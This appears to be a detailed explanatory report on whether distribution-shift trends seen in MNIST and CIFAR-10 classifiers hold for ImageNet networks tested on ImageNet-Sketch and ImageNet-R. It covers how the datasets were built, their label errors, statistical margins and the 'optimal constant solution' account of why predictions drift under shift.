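# Do distribution-shift trends from MNIST and CIFAR-10 hold for ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R?

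## The question and the datasets behind it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "frog" or "truck", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from a large set of labelled examples called the training set. They tend to do well on new pictures that resemble those examples and worse, sometimes far worse, on pictures that do not. For example, a network that learned to recognize frogs from photographs may fail to recognize one in a pencil drawing. Such a difference between training and test pictures is usually called distribution shift.

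Much of the research on distribution shift starts with two small image datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains thumbnail photographs of animals and vehicles. Researchers need to check whether the findings also hold for larger networks and more detailed images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) had seen a pattern in how networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 respond to unfamiliar inputs, and wanted to know whether it "would scale to larger models and datasets". They used ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, as the larger dataset and took unfamiliar inputs from two test sets made for ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains renditions other than ordinary photographs, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. The same question applies to many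 other small-scale findings about confidence, accuracy or training methods, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them.

### The three datasets

MNIST is the oldest and easiest of the three datasets. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe each image as a single digit, scaled to fit a 20×20-pixel box and centred in a 28×28 greyscale image. There are 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A plain linear classifier gets 12% of the test digits wrong, and by 2012 a committee of 35 networks had cut the error to 0.23%.

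CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks are excluded from both the automobile and truck classes.

ImageNet is a database of some 14 million images, but in work on classifiers the name nearly always means ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class subset used in an annual competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, then paid crowd workers to confirm that each one showed the intended object. When they rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The organisers kept the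 test labels private, so most researchers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead.

| Dataset | Image size (pixels) | Classes | Training images | Typical network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 4 layers (2 convolutional, 2 fully connected) |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | ResNet-20 |
| ImageNet-1k | varies; often resized to about 256 × 256, colour | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | ResNet-50 |

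The last column lists the networks Kang and colleagues used. A convolutional layer scans the image with small learned filters, while a fully connected layer combines all its inputs at once. ResNet is a widely used family of convolutional networks, and the number in each name is its number of layers. The ImageNet size is a convention, since the original photographs come at full resolution and in many shapes. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) is an early example of resizing them all to 256 by 256.

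*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and roughly 100 times as many pixels per image. But ImageNet has fewer training images per class, between 732 and 1,300 compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Its classes are also much more specific, with 120 dog breeds in place of CIFAR-10's single "dog" class. ImageNet networks make more mistakes even without distribution shift. A standard ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of ordinary ImageNet validation images, while 6% error is routine for a CIFAR-10 network.

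### What counts as a shift

A distribution here means the source of the images and how often each kind of image appears. In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different one. Some researchers use "OOD" only for objects outside the classes a network was trained to recognize, such as a bicycle shown to a digit classifier. In this report, the term covers objects from those classes in an unfamiliar form, so every image still has a correct label among the network's classes.

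Kang and colleagues work with covariate shift, which they define in the standard way. During training, images *x* follow a distribution P_train(x), and each label *y* has probability P(y|x) given the image. At test time, the images follow a different distribution, P_OOD(x) ≠ P_train(x), but P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a frog in thick fog looks unlike the frogs in the training set, but its correct label is still "frog".

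The second half of that definition is hard to guarantee. Most people will read a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees as a 9, although its label is still 6. Enough noise can make an image unrecognisable. A network's failure on such images is little evidence of how well it copes with shift, because a person would fail too.

Shifts can also be synthetic or natural. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if somebody makes it by modifying existing images to test robustness, and natural if the test set consists only of unmodified images. Adding random coloured specks to a photograph of a frog creates a synthetic shift. A test set of frog watercolours that people posted online gives a natural shift, even though the pictures are painted, because nobody altered them for the test.

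MNIST was designed to remove a natural distribution shift. The US standards agency NIST had collected one batch of digits from Census Bureau employees, intended for training, and another from high-school students, intended for testing. The employees wrote far more legibly. LeCun and colleagues judged that this split could not support sensible conclusions, so they mixed the two batches in equal parts in both the training and test sets.

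### The usual small-scale shifts

The most common shift with MNIST is rotation: the network learns upright digits, and the experimenter then tilts the test digits by increasing angles. Another is recolouring, where the experimenter tints the digits, often so that colour correlates with the label during training but not at test time. The shape still identifies the digit, but a network that has relied on colour will misclassify digits.

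The main distribution-shift test for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-10-C, where the final C stands for corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it, with programs for 15 kinds of damage in four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. (*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts 19 kinds for the CIFAR version, and 15 plus four spare ones for ImageNet.) *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in running all its corruption experiments at severity five. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses the ImageNet version, drops severity five because the damage often hides the object. This difference matters when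 comparing studies, because a curve that bends sharply at severity five may reflect images that nobody could label.

CIFAR-10.1 is a very mild natural shift. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) picked about 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the pool of 80 million thumbnails from which CIFAR-10 came. They followed the original labelling instructions, with one author in the role of the student labellers and another checking the choices. They also matched the mix of search terms within each class, including "stealth bomber", the most common term for CIFAR-10's airplanes. Standard networks still fell from about 93% accuracy on the original test set to about 85% on the new one.

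Most of these small-scale shifts are synthetic, while ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are both natural. So when a researcher tests whether a trend from noised CIFAR-10 images holds on ImageNet-Sketch, both the kind of shift and the scale of the network and its data change. If the trend disappears, either change could be the reason. ImageNet-C helps separate the two because it applies the same 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, which changes the scale but not the kind of shift.

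Even then the match is imperfect. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) remarked in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the first version of their benchmark paper, that tests on corrupted 32-by-32 images were "not predictive of corruption robustness on larger images". The remark is a single sentence, and they have since replaced the paper with a version that came with a CIFAR-10 edition of the benchmark. Still, they had doubts from the start about applying results from small images to larger ones.

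### Why researchers start small

The most obvious reason to experiment on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 is that training on them takes little compute. Jordan (2024) describes a method that trains a model to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 seconds on a single data-centre GPU. By contrast, Recht and colleagues noted in 2019 that experiments with new network designs on ImageNet had long been out of reach for many research groups.

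Fast training also makes it practical to repeat runs many times. This matters because two networks with the same design and data come out slightly different, since training begins from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and found a gap of 1.4 percentage points in accuracy between the best and worst runs. This variation makes small improvements hard to detect. Jordan estimates that confirming a gain of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs, which would take 11.1 hours at an ordinary five minutes per run and 7.3 minutes with the fast method.

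Most of that spread is harmless on ordinary test data. When Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half, the fully trained runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other, so they were hardly better networks. Under distribution shift, however, repeated runs differ in their real accuracy on the new kind of image as well as in their luck with a particular test set. An ImageNet result from a single trained network is therefore less reliable on a shifted test set than on the ordinary one, and research groups can often afford to train only one network on ImageNet.

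Experiments on small datasets also tend to offer control over the strength of the shift, although synthetic shifts allow this at any scale. Taori and colleagues call synthetic shifts a good starting point because they are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image. An experimenter can rotate a digit by 10, 20 and then 30 degrees and plot the results, but has no comparable scale for how sketch-like an image is. However, it is uncertain what the resulting curve implies about natural shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur very well, but also other experiments that found no correlation between robustness to the usual synthetic corruptions and robustness to natural ones.

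### Direction, form and size

A trend may hold in one sense but not in another, so it helps to grade the agreement. A trend carries over in direction if the effect has the same sign at both scales, in form if it also follows the same kind of curve, and in size if the magnitude matches as well.

In an invented example, a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence falls linearly as noise increases, from 90% on clean images to 80%, 70% and 60% at three evenly spaced noise levels. An ImageNet network starts lower, at 80%, and is tested on its own version of the same three levels. The table shows four possible results of the retest.

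| ImageNet confidence: clean, then three noise levels (invented) | What carries over |
|---|---|
| 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% | direction, form and size |
| 80%, 76%, 72%, 68% | direction and form: still a straight line, but a shallower one |
| 80%, 79%, 77%, 60% | direction only: confidence falls, but mostly at the end |
| 80%, 81%, 83%, 86% | nothing: confidence rises |

Showing the direction of a trend takes less evidence than establishing its form. Testing one ImageNet network on ordinary photographs, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R gives three points, and researchers did not set the distances between them. Those points are enough to show a direction but rarely enough to establish a curve. Firm claims about form require either a shift with adjustable strength, such as ImageNet-C, or many networks to plot against one another.

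Accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k are also hard to compare because the datasets have different numbers of classes. Random guessing is right one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in a thousand on ImageNet-1k. A CIFAR-10 network that falls from 90% accuracy to 10% is therefore no better than chance, while an ImageNet network that falls from 76% to 10% is still right a hundred times as often as chance.

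## How ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were built and what they measure

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R use ImageNet's class labels, so researchers can test a network trained on ImageNet on them without retraining it. The two datasets differ in where their images came from, who checked those images and how many classes they cover, and these differences affect how to interpret a score on either one.

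### Collecting the sketches

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method that discourages networks from relying on local patterns. Earlier sketch collections covered 7, 125 or 345 classes. Wang and colleagues wanted one that matched ImageNet's validation set, with about 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes.

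The ImageNet-Sketch images came from Google Images searches for "sketch of" followed by each class name, with the colour filter set to black and white. Each search supplied 100 results, which were checked by hand to remove irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes. Classes with fewer than 50 drawings left were brought up to 50 with flipped and rotated copies. These copies add little information, since a network that fails on a drawing will often fail on its mirror image too.

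Wang and colleagues give the total as 50,000 images, both in their paper and on their project page, *ImageNet Sketch*. The released set is slightly larger, with 50,889 images according to TensorFlow, a software library that distributes it, so some classes must have more than 50 images.

The original results also imply a total above 50,000. Wang and colleagues tested AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, and a version of it tuned with their method. Both networks labelled the same 5,025 drawings correctly. AlexNet labelled another 1,098 correctly, for a total of 6,123, and the tuned version another 1,617, for 6,642. Those totals would be 12.25% and 13.28% of 50,000 images, but the reported accuracies are 12.04% and 13.06%, which imply about 50,855 and 50,858 images. Even allowing for rounding, the implied total is a dozen images or more short of 50,889, a gap far too small to affect any conclusion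 about distribution shift.

### Collecting the renditions

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's classes. They searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo", "plush object" and "video game". Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then selected the correct results, such as the pictures from a "lighthouse cartoon" search that were renditions of lighthouses. Graduate students checked the label of each remaining image and removed images that fitted more than one label.

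Hendrycks and colleagues had several reasons for using only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in ImageNet-R. Some objects, such as radiators, are not popular subjects for artists, so renditions of them are hard to find. Other classes are too alike to tell apart in a drawing. If all the classes had been included, crowd workers would have had to distinguish cartoons of Norwich terriers from cartoons of Norfolk terriers, and many labels would have been wrong. They also wanted a network's mistakes to be egregious, and confusing two similar terriers is not. Finally, a few ImageNet classes, such as triceratops, already contain many renditions, so a drawing of one would be familiar to the network.

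The class list in the supplement by Hendrycks and colleagues retains some fine distinctions. Its 31 kinds of dog include both the toy poodle and the standard poodle.

| | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 50,889 | 30,000 |
| Classes | 1,000 | 200 |
| Main source | Google Images | Flickr |
| Content | black-and-white sketches | paintings, toys, cartoons, tattoos, sculptures, sketches and others |
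| Checked by | the researchers | crowd workers, then graduate students |
| ID comparison | all 50,000 ImageNet validation images | the 10,000 validation images of the same 200 classes |

### Why these pictures are unfamiliar to an ImageNet network

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that ImageNet's annotators were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." ImageNet therefore contains very few renditions, which makes both test sets a distribution shift for networks trained on it.

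ImageNet's training set still contains some renditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions and ran it on the training set. It labelled 1.2% of the images (about 15,000) as renditions, or 0.4% with a stricter threshold.

A hand count of the validation set gives a similar share. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and marked any object shown as a toy, drawing or other rendition. Among the 31,448 images with a single correct label, 410 (1.3%) showed only a rendition. These were harder than photographs even for strong networks. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, classified 79% of them correctly, compared with 89% of all single-label images.

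Both sets fit the definition of covariate shift well, because "tricycle" is still the right label for a drawing of a tricycle. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. That evidence does not come from these two test sets, but it suggests that a network's failures on them are more meaningful than failures on images obscured by heavy noise.

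Sketches lack colour and most texture but keep outlines and the arrangement of parts, so ImageNet-Sketch mainly measures whether a network can recognise an object from its shape. Wang and colleagues found drawings on which AlexNet seemed to rely on a local detail instead. AlexNet labelled a stethoscope as a hook and an Afghan hound as a mop, perhaps because of a curve in the first drawing and the fur in the second. Wang and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they do not show how common such mistakes are.

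ImageNet-R is harder to interpret than ImageNet-Sketch because its renditions differ from photographs in different ways. A plush toy has depth and shading but the wrong material, while an origami bird also has the wrong outline. The overall score averages these styles, so two networks with the same score may fail on different ones.

ImageNet-R also contains some ordinary photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 5% of its images are natural. Part of this figure may reflect a difference in definitions, because they generally counted an image as natural if it had fine, realistic texture. A detailed sculpture could therefore count as natural for them and as a rendition for Hendrycks and colleagues.

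The stray photographs probably inflate the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet networks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the misplaced images from seven rendition test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The average accuracy of a model trained only on natural images fell from 22.0% to 17.8%, while that of a model whose training data included many renditions barely changed, from 40.5% to 40.8%. These are averages over all seven sets, so the effect on ImageNet-R alone could be larger or smaller.

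### Shared drawings

ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Before adding them, Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, all-black images and the "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, so the 200 shared classes could supply at most about 10,000 images, or a third of ImageNet-R.

A trend that appears on both test sets therefore has less support than it would from two independent tests. The sets also overlap in style among the images they don't share. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet networks that differed only in their random seed, then compared their accuracies on five test sets. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14). For every other pair of test sets, R² was below 0.01. Jordan suggests that the two are correlated because both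 contain many sketch-like images. The shared drawings would have the same effect. Researchers who want a more independent check could leave the line drawings out of ImageNet-R.

### Wrong labels

No one has relabelled either set in full. Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of errors using two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. They looked only at images on which the two models agreed. On ImageNet's photographs, the agreed answer was wrong 4.7% of the time, judged by the corrected labels. On ImageNet-Sketch, the models agreed on 33,120 images, and their answer contradicted the official label on 13.4% of these. Volkov and colleagues attributed the excess to bad labels:

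(13.38% − 4.74%) × 33,120 ≈ 2,861 images

This is 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch. The same calculation for ImageNet-R gives 456 images, or 1.5%. The lower figure is consistent with ImageNet-R's two rounds of checking and its avoidance of easily confused classes.

These figures are better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds. Volkov and colleagues call them lower bounds because the figures leave out errors among the images on which the models disagreed. But the calculation assumes that the models are wrong together no more often on drawings than on photographs, which is doubtful because both models were less accurate on the renditions in ImageNet's own validation set. If the models share more mistakes on drawings, some of the 2,861 labels are correct after all.

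*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with one annotator judging 34% of a sample of sketches to be mislabelled. The sample came from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a strong model had failed to classify, and such images are especially likely to have wrong labels. In ImageNet's validation set, Guo found that 11.1% of labels were wrong overall, but 61% were wrong among images whose labels none of the 66 tested classifiers predicted. The 34% therefore does not apply to ImageNet-Sketch as a whole, but it is a reason for caution about studying only the sketches that every network fails on.

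Label errors hardly affect the results for older networks, which get most of the images wrong anyway, but they matter more for strong models. If 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch's labels are wrong, a model that recognised every drawing would score only about 94%.

### Reading a score

A model's score on a shifted test set is hard to interpret without its score on images like those it was trained on. The natural comparison for ImageNet-Sketch is the full ImageNet validation set, which has the same 1,000 classes. For ImageNet-R, it is ImageNet-200, the validation images of the same 200 classes. The ID–OOD gap is the difference between a model's error rates on the shifted set and its comparison set.

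Hendrycks and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 mislabels 7.9% of ImageNet-200 and 63.9% of ImageNet-R, a gap of 56.0 points. Using the full ImageNet validation set, where ResNet-50's error is 23.9%, would understate the gap as 40.0 points, because classifying images into all of ImageNet's classes is harder than classifying them into 200. Taori and colleagues likewise restricted ImageNet to ImageNet-R's classes before comparing accuracies.

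The network should also choose from the same classes in both tests. Limiting it to the 200 classes can only raise its accuracy, because it can no longer misclassify an image as one of the other 800. A study that applies this limit to only one test set will mismeasure the accuracy gap.

Even a correctly measured gap can mislead. These are four of the results that Hendrycks and colleagues report:

| Network | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | Gap (points) |
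|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 with an attention module (CBAM) | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

Adversarial training, which means training a network on images with tiny changes calculated to fool it, raises error by 17.2 points on the familiar images and by 4.7 points on the renditions. The gap between the two error rates shrinks by 12.5 points only because error rises more on the familiar images, so the smaller gap isn't evidence of greater robustness. A network that guessed at random among the 200 classes would have an error of 99.5% on both sets and no gap at all.

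By contrast, the attention module, which helps the network weigh some features and image regions more than others, slightly lowers error on both test sets but does not shrink the gap. ResNet-152, a deeper network, has lower error on both sets and a smaller gap. Readers need both error rates to distinguish these cases, because a reported reduction in the gap may only mean that the network became worse at ordinary photographs.

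Scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are not comparable with each other either. ImageNet-R has fewer classes, and its creators chose them partly because they are easy to tell apart. A network that scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Sketch is not necessarily better at recognizing toys and paintings than sketches.

### How large a difference has to be

Test scores are uncertain partly because a test set is a sample of all possible sketches or renditions. For a network with accuracy *p* on *n* independently chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 50,000 images, this is at most 0.22 percentage points, when accuracy is 50%. For ResNet-50's accuracy, the standard error is about 0.28 points on ImageNet-R and 0.27 on ImageNet-200, so the 56.0-point gap between them has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.8 points. The true margin is a little wider if a test set contains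 near-copies, because those images are not independent.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. With AlexNet and its tuned version, one network was right and the other wrong on 1,098 + 1,617 = 2,715 sketches. Their accuracies differed by 1.02 points, with a standard error of about √2,715 / 50,889, or 0.10 points. Treating the two scores as independent would have doubled the standard error to 0.21 points.

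The run-to-run variation described earlier adds a second kind of uncertainty. Jordan separated luck with a particular test set from real differences in quality with the formula

σ² = n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

Here V is the variance in test error across runs, and eᵢ is the share of runs that mislabel image *i*. The sum gives the variance we would expect if each network's mistakes on different images were independent. The remaining variance reflects real differences between the networks.

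On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across runs was 0.149 points, but only 0.033 after this correction. On ImageNet's validation set, it was 0.118 points before the correction and 0.034 after. The spread is therefore about as small on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, at least for ordinary test images.

The next table shows how much the real differences between runs grow under distribution shift. It gives the corrected standard deviations and the accuracy difference that 95% of pairs of runs would fall within if accuracies follow a normal distribution. ImageNet-V2 is a set of new photographs collected to imitate the ImageNet validation set.

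| Test set | Standard deviation across runs (points) | 95% of pairs differ by less than (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet validation | 0.034 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 0.71 |

The spread is more than seven times as large on ImageNet-Sketch as on the validation set. Jordan measured this only on ImageNet networks, so these experiments do not show whether it also occurs on shifted versions of CIFAR-10.

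Actual test scores vary somewhat more than the table suggests because they also include chance variation specific to the test set. At most, this variation raises the 95% limit to about 0.94 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. As a rule of thumb, a difference of less than one point between two networks, each trained once, is weak evidence that one method is better. Averaging five runs of each method lowers the limit to about 0.4 points.

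This threshold comes from ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, and other designs may vary more or less. It is probably too strict for comparing AlexNet with its tuned version, which started from AlexNet's trained weights. But it is a useful guide for small effects. For instance, pretraining ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet lowered its ImageNet-R error from 63.9% to 62.8%, barely more than the threshold. The 56-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

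### What the two sets leave out

Both sets test models on changes in how an image depicts an object. They do not systematically vary the camera angle, the country where a photograph was taken or the object's surroundings.

Hendrycks and colleagues built separate datasets for some of these changes. DeepFashion Remixed contains clothing photographs that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of each garment is hidden. StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of businesses from different countries, years and cameras. Networks trained on storefronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada made roughly twice as many errors on French ones. None of the data augmentation methods the researchers tested helped much, although several had helped on ImageNet-R. A trend that holds for renditions may therefore fail for other natural shifts. These datasets have their own classes and training images,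 so researchers cannot directly test an existing ImageNet network on them.

ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, and many of its classes match ImageNet's. Across Jordan's 1,000 networks, which were trained with different random seeds, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001).

A network could also use the background to identify an object. Wang and colleagues give the example that people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. A network could learn to tell them apart by looking for water. Many sketches have no background, which would remove this clue, but they also lack colour and texture, so we can't tell from a failure on such a sketch which missing clue the network needed.

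Neither set includes objects from outside ImageNet's classes, so neither can test whether a network detects when none of its labels fit. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests this with images from ImageNet's own validation set. It starts with 2,597 images that the recent relabelling assigned to none of the 1,000 classes, and keeps those that show a genuine object of some other kind. Most earlier tests took images of unfamiliar objects from other collections, so a network might have detected a difference in photographic style instead of a new object.

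Many current models train on web data that includes plenty of drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R may not be a shift for them at all. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a training set of about 57 million natural images so that researchers could again test large models on a style the models had not seen. LAION-C, a test set from 2025, instead uses synthetic distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data, which makes it more a successor to ImageNet-C than to ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R.

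## Predictions that drift towards a constant

An image classifier outputs a probability for every class, even when the image is unlike anything in its training set. Kang and colleagues found that as images became less like the training data, networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave more similar outputs for different images, and these outputs moved towards one fixed prediction. This pattern is more regular than many researchers have expected. They expected the outputs to be erratic and often wrong with high confidence. Kang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in an ImageNet network.

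### The best prediction without an image

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every image. The output with the lowest average loss on the training set is the optimal constant solution, or OCS:

f\* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct label of example *i*, and L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The images do not appear in the formula, so the OCS depends only on the training labels and the choice of loss.

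Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If a share q_k of the training labels belongs to class *k*, a constant prediction *p* has an average loss of

−Σ q_k ln p_k = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the class frequencies and does not depend on *p*. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the best constant prediction is the class frequencies. These are 10% per class for CIFAR-10 and about 0.5% per class for 200 ImageNet classes, where they vary slightly because some classes have more training images than others.

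With squared error, the average loss of a constant *f* is (f − ȳ)² + s², where ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the labels. The OCS is therefore the mean label.

A third loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, suits networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty, such as a person's age from a photograph. The network outputs a mean μ and a variance *v*, and the loss is ln v + (y − μ)²/v. The best constant mean is again ȳ, which leaves an average loss of ln v + s²/v. Its derivative, 1/v − s²/v², is zero at v = s². The OCS is thus the average age in the training set, with an uncertainty as wide as the whole spread of ages. (The appendix by Kang and colleagues prints this formula for the standard deviation, but it gives the variance.)

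For all three losses, the OCS is a cautious, or at least middling, prediction. The hypothesis is that a network's output approaches the OCS as its input becomes less likely under the training distribution.

### Measuring the drift

In one demonstration, Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten 6s by increasing angles and added increasing noise to photographs of automobiles. Their classifiers' average predictions flattened towards 10% per class.

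The drift could have a simpler explanation than the hypothesis. If a network's raw outputs all shrink towards zero, its predicted probabilities even out, and with balanced classes the OCS is also an even distribution. Networks trained with the Gaussian loss help to separate the two explanations. Their predicted variance rose towards the OCS as the shift increased, whereas a general shrinking of outputs would have lowered it.

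Average predictions can also be misleading. If a network assigned each of ten rotated 6s to a different digit with full confidence, the average prediction would be 10% per digit, even though no single prediction was close to the OCS. In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each prediction's distance from the OCS and then averaging the distances.

For classifiers, that distance is the KL divergence from the network's prediction P to the OCS, Σ P_k ln(P_k/q_k). When all K classes are equally common, it equals ln K minus the entropy of the prediction, so a prediction closer to the OCS is a less certain one. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, the hypothesis is therefore almost entirely about uncertainty.

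The size of the distance depends on the number of classes. Take a prediction that gives 0.9 to one class and spreads the rest evenly. With 10 classes, its distance from uniform is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.0111/0.1) ≈ 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. With 200 classes, the same calculation gives 4.44 nats.

| Probability of the top class, rest spread evenly | Distance with 10 classes | Distance with 200 classes |
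|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 5.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| uniform | 0 | 0 |

A 200-class network that gives its top class a probability of 0.5 is further from the OCS than a 10-class network that gives its top class 0.9. Raw distances therefore cannot be used to compare the strength of the drift on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Dividing each distance by its maximum, ln K for K classes, narrows the difference but does not remove it. At a top probability of 0.9, the distance is 76% of the maximum with 10 classes and 84% with 200.

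Kang and colleagues add that distances are only comparable between test sets with roughly the same mix of labels. Some classes may produce more confident predictions than others, so a different mix could change the average distance even if the images were equally familiar.

They also measured how unfamiliar each test set is. They passed training and test images through a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features to tell the two sets apart, using equal numbers of images from each. The OOD score is the average probability of "test set" that this classifier assigns to test images. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

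A test set can be easy to distinguish from the training set and still be easy to classify. If it contained only the snowy photographs from the training set, it would get a high OOD score, yet a network would probably classify them well. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with a similar case. The score also cannot exceed 1. Black-and-white sketches are so easy to tell from colour photographs that they probably score close to 1 already, so a more extreme kind of drawing could hardly score higher.

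Across eight datasets and three losses, the models' predictions were generally closer to the OCS on test sets with higher OOD scores. The experiments covered corrupted photographs, drawings and clip art of household objects, skin lesions from patients in different countries, blurred faces and product reviews. Each result is an average over five training runs.

The evidence on transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many recent image models, is weaker than this list suggests. The only transformer was DistilBERT, a text model, which Kang and colleagues tested on Amazon reviews by new users. To strengthen the shift, they kept only the reviews that DistilBERT misclassified. Classifiers are usually less certain when they are wrong, so this selection would move the predictions towards the OCS even if the new users' reviews were just like the training data.

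### Why the outputs might drift

The proposed explanation concerns how information about an image passes through the network. A typical layer computes σ(Wφ + b), where φ is the vector of features from the previous layer, W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned biases, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the information about the image is in Wφ, because the biases are the same for every image.

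Kang and colleagues first compared the average squared length of Wφ on shifted and ordinary images. In the later layers of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this average fell as they increased the rotation or noise, and it fell more in deeper layers.

They traced the shrinkage to the direction of the feature vectors. A weight matrix W amplifies some directions and nearly ignores others. For example, suppose a layer multiplies the first of two features by 3 and ignores the second. The feature vectors (2, 0) and (0.4, 1.96) are about equally long, but the layer turns them into 6 and 1.2. In real networks, they measured the share of a feature vector's length that lies along the directions W amplifies most (its top singular vectors). Training had fitted W to the features of training images, and this share fell as the shift from those images increased.

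Once Wφ is small, the biases largely determine the output. To isolate the biases' effect, Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero and calculated the output of the remaining layers. The result was close to the OCS for networks trained with either cross-entropy or squared error.

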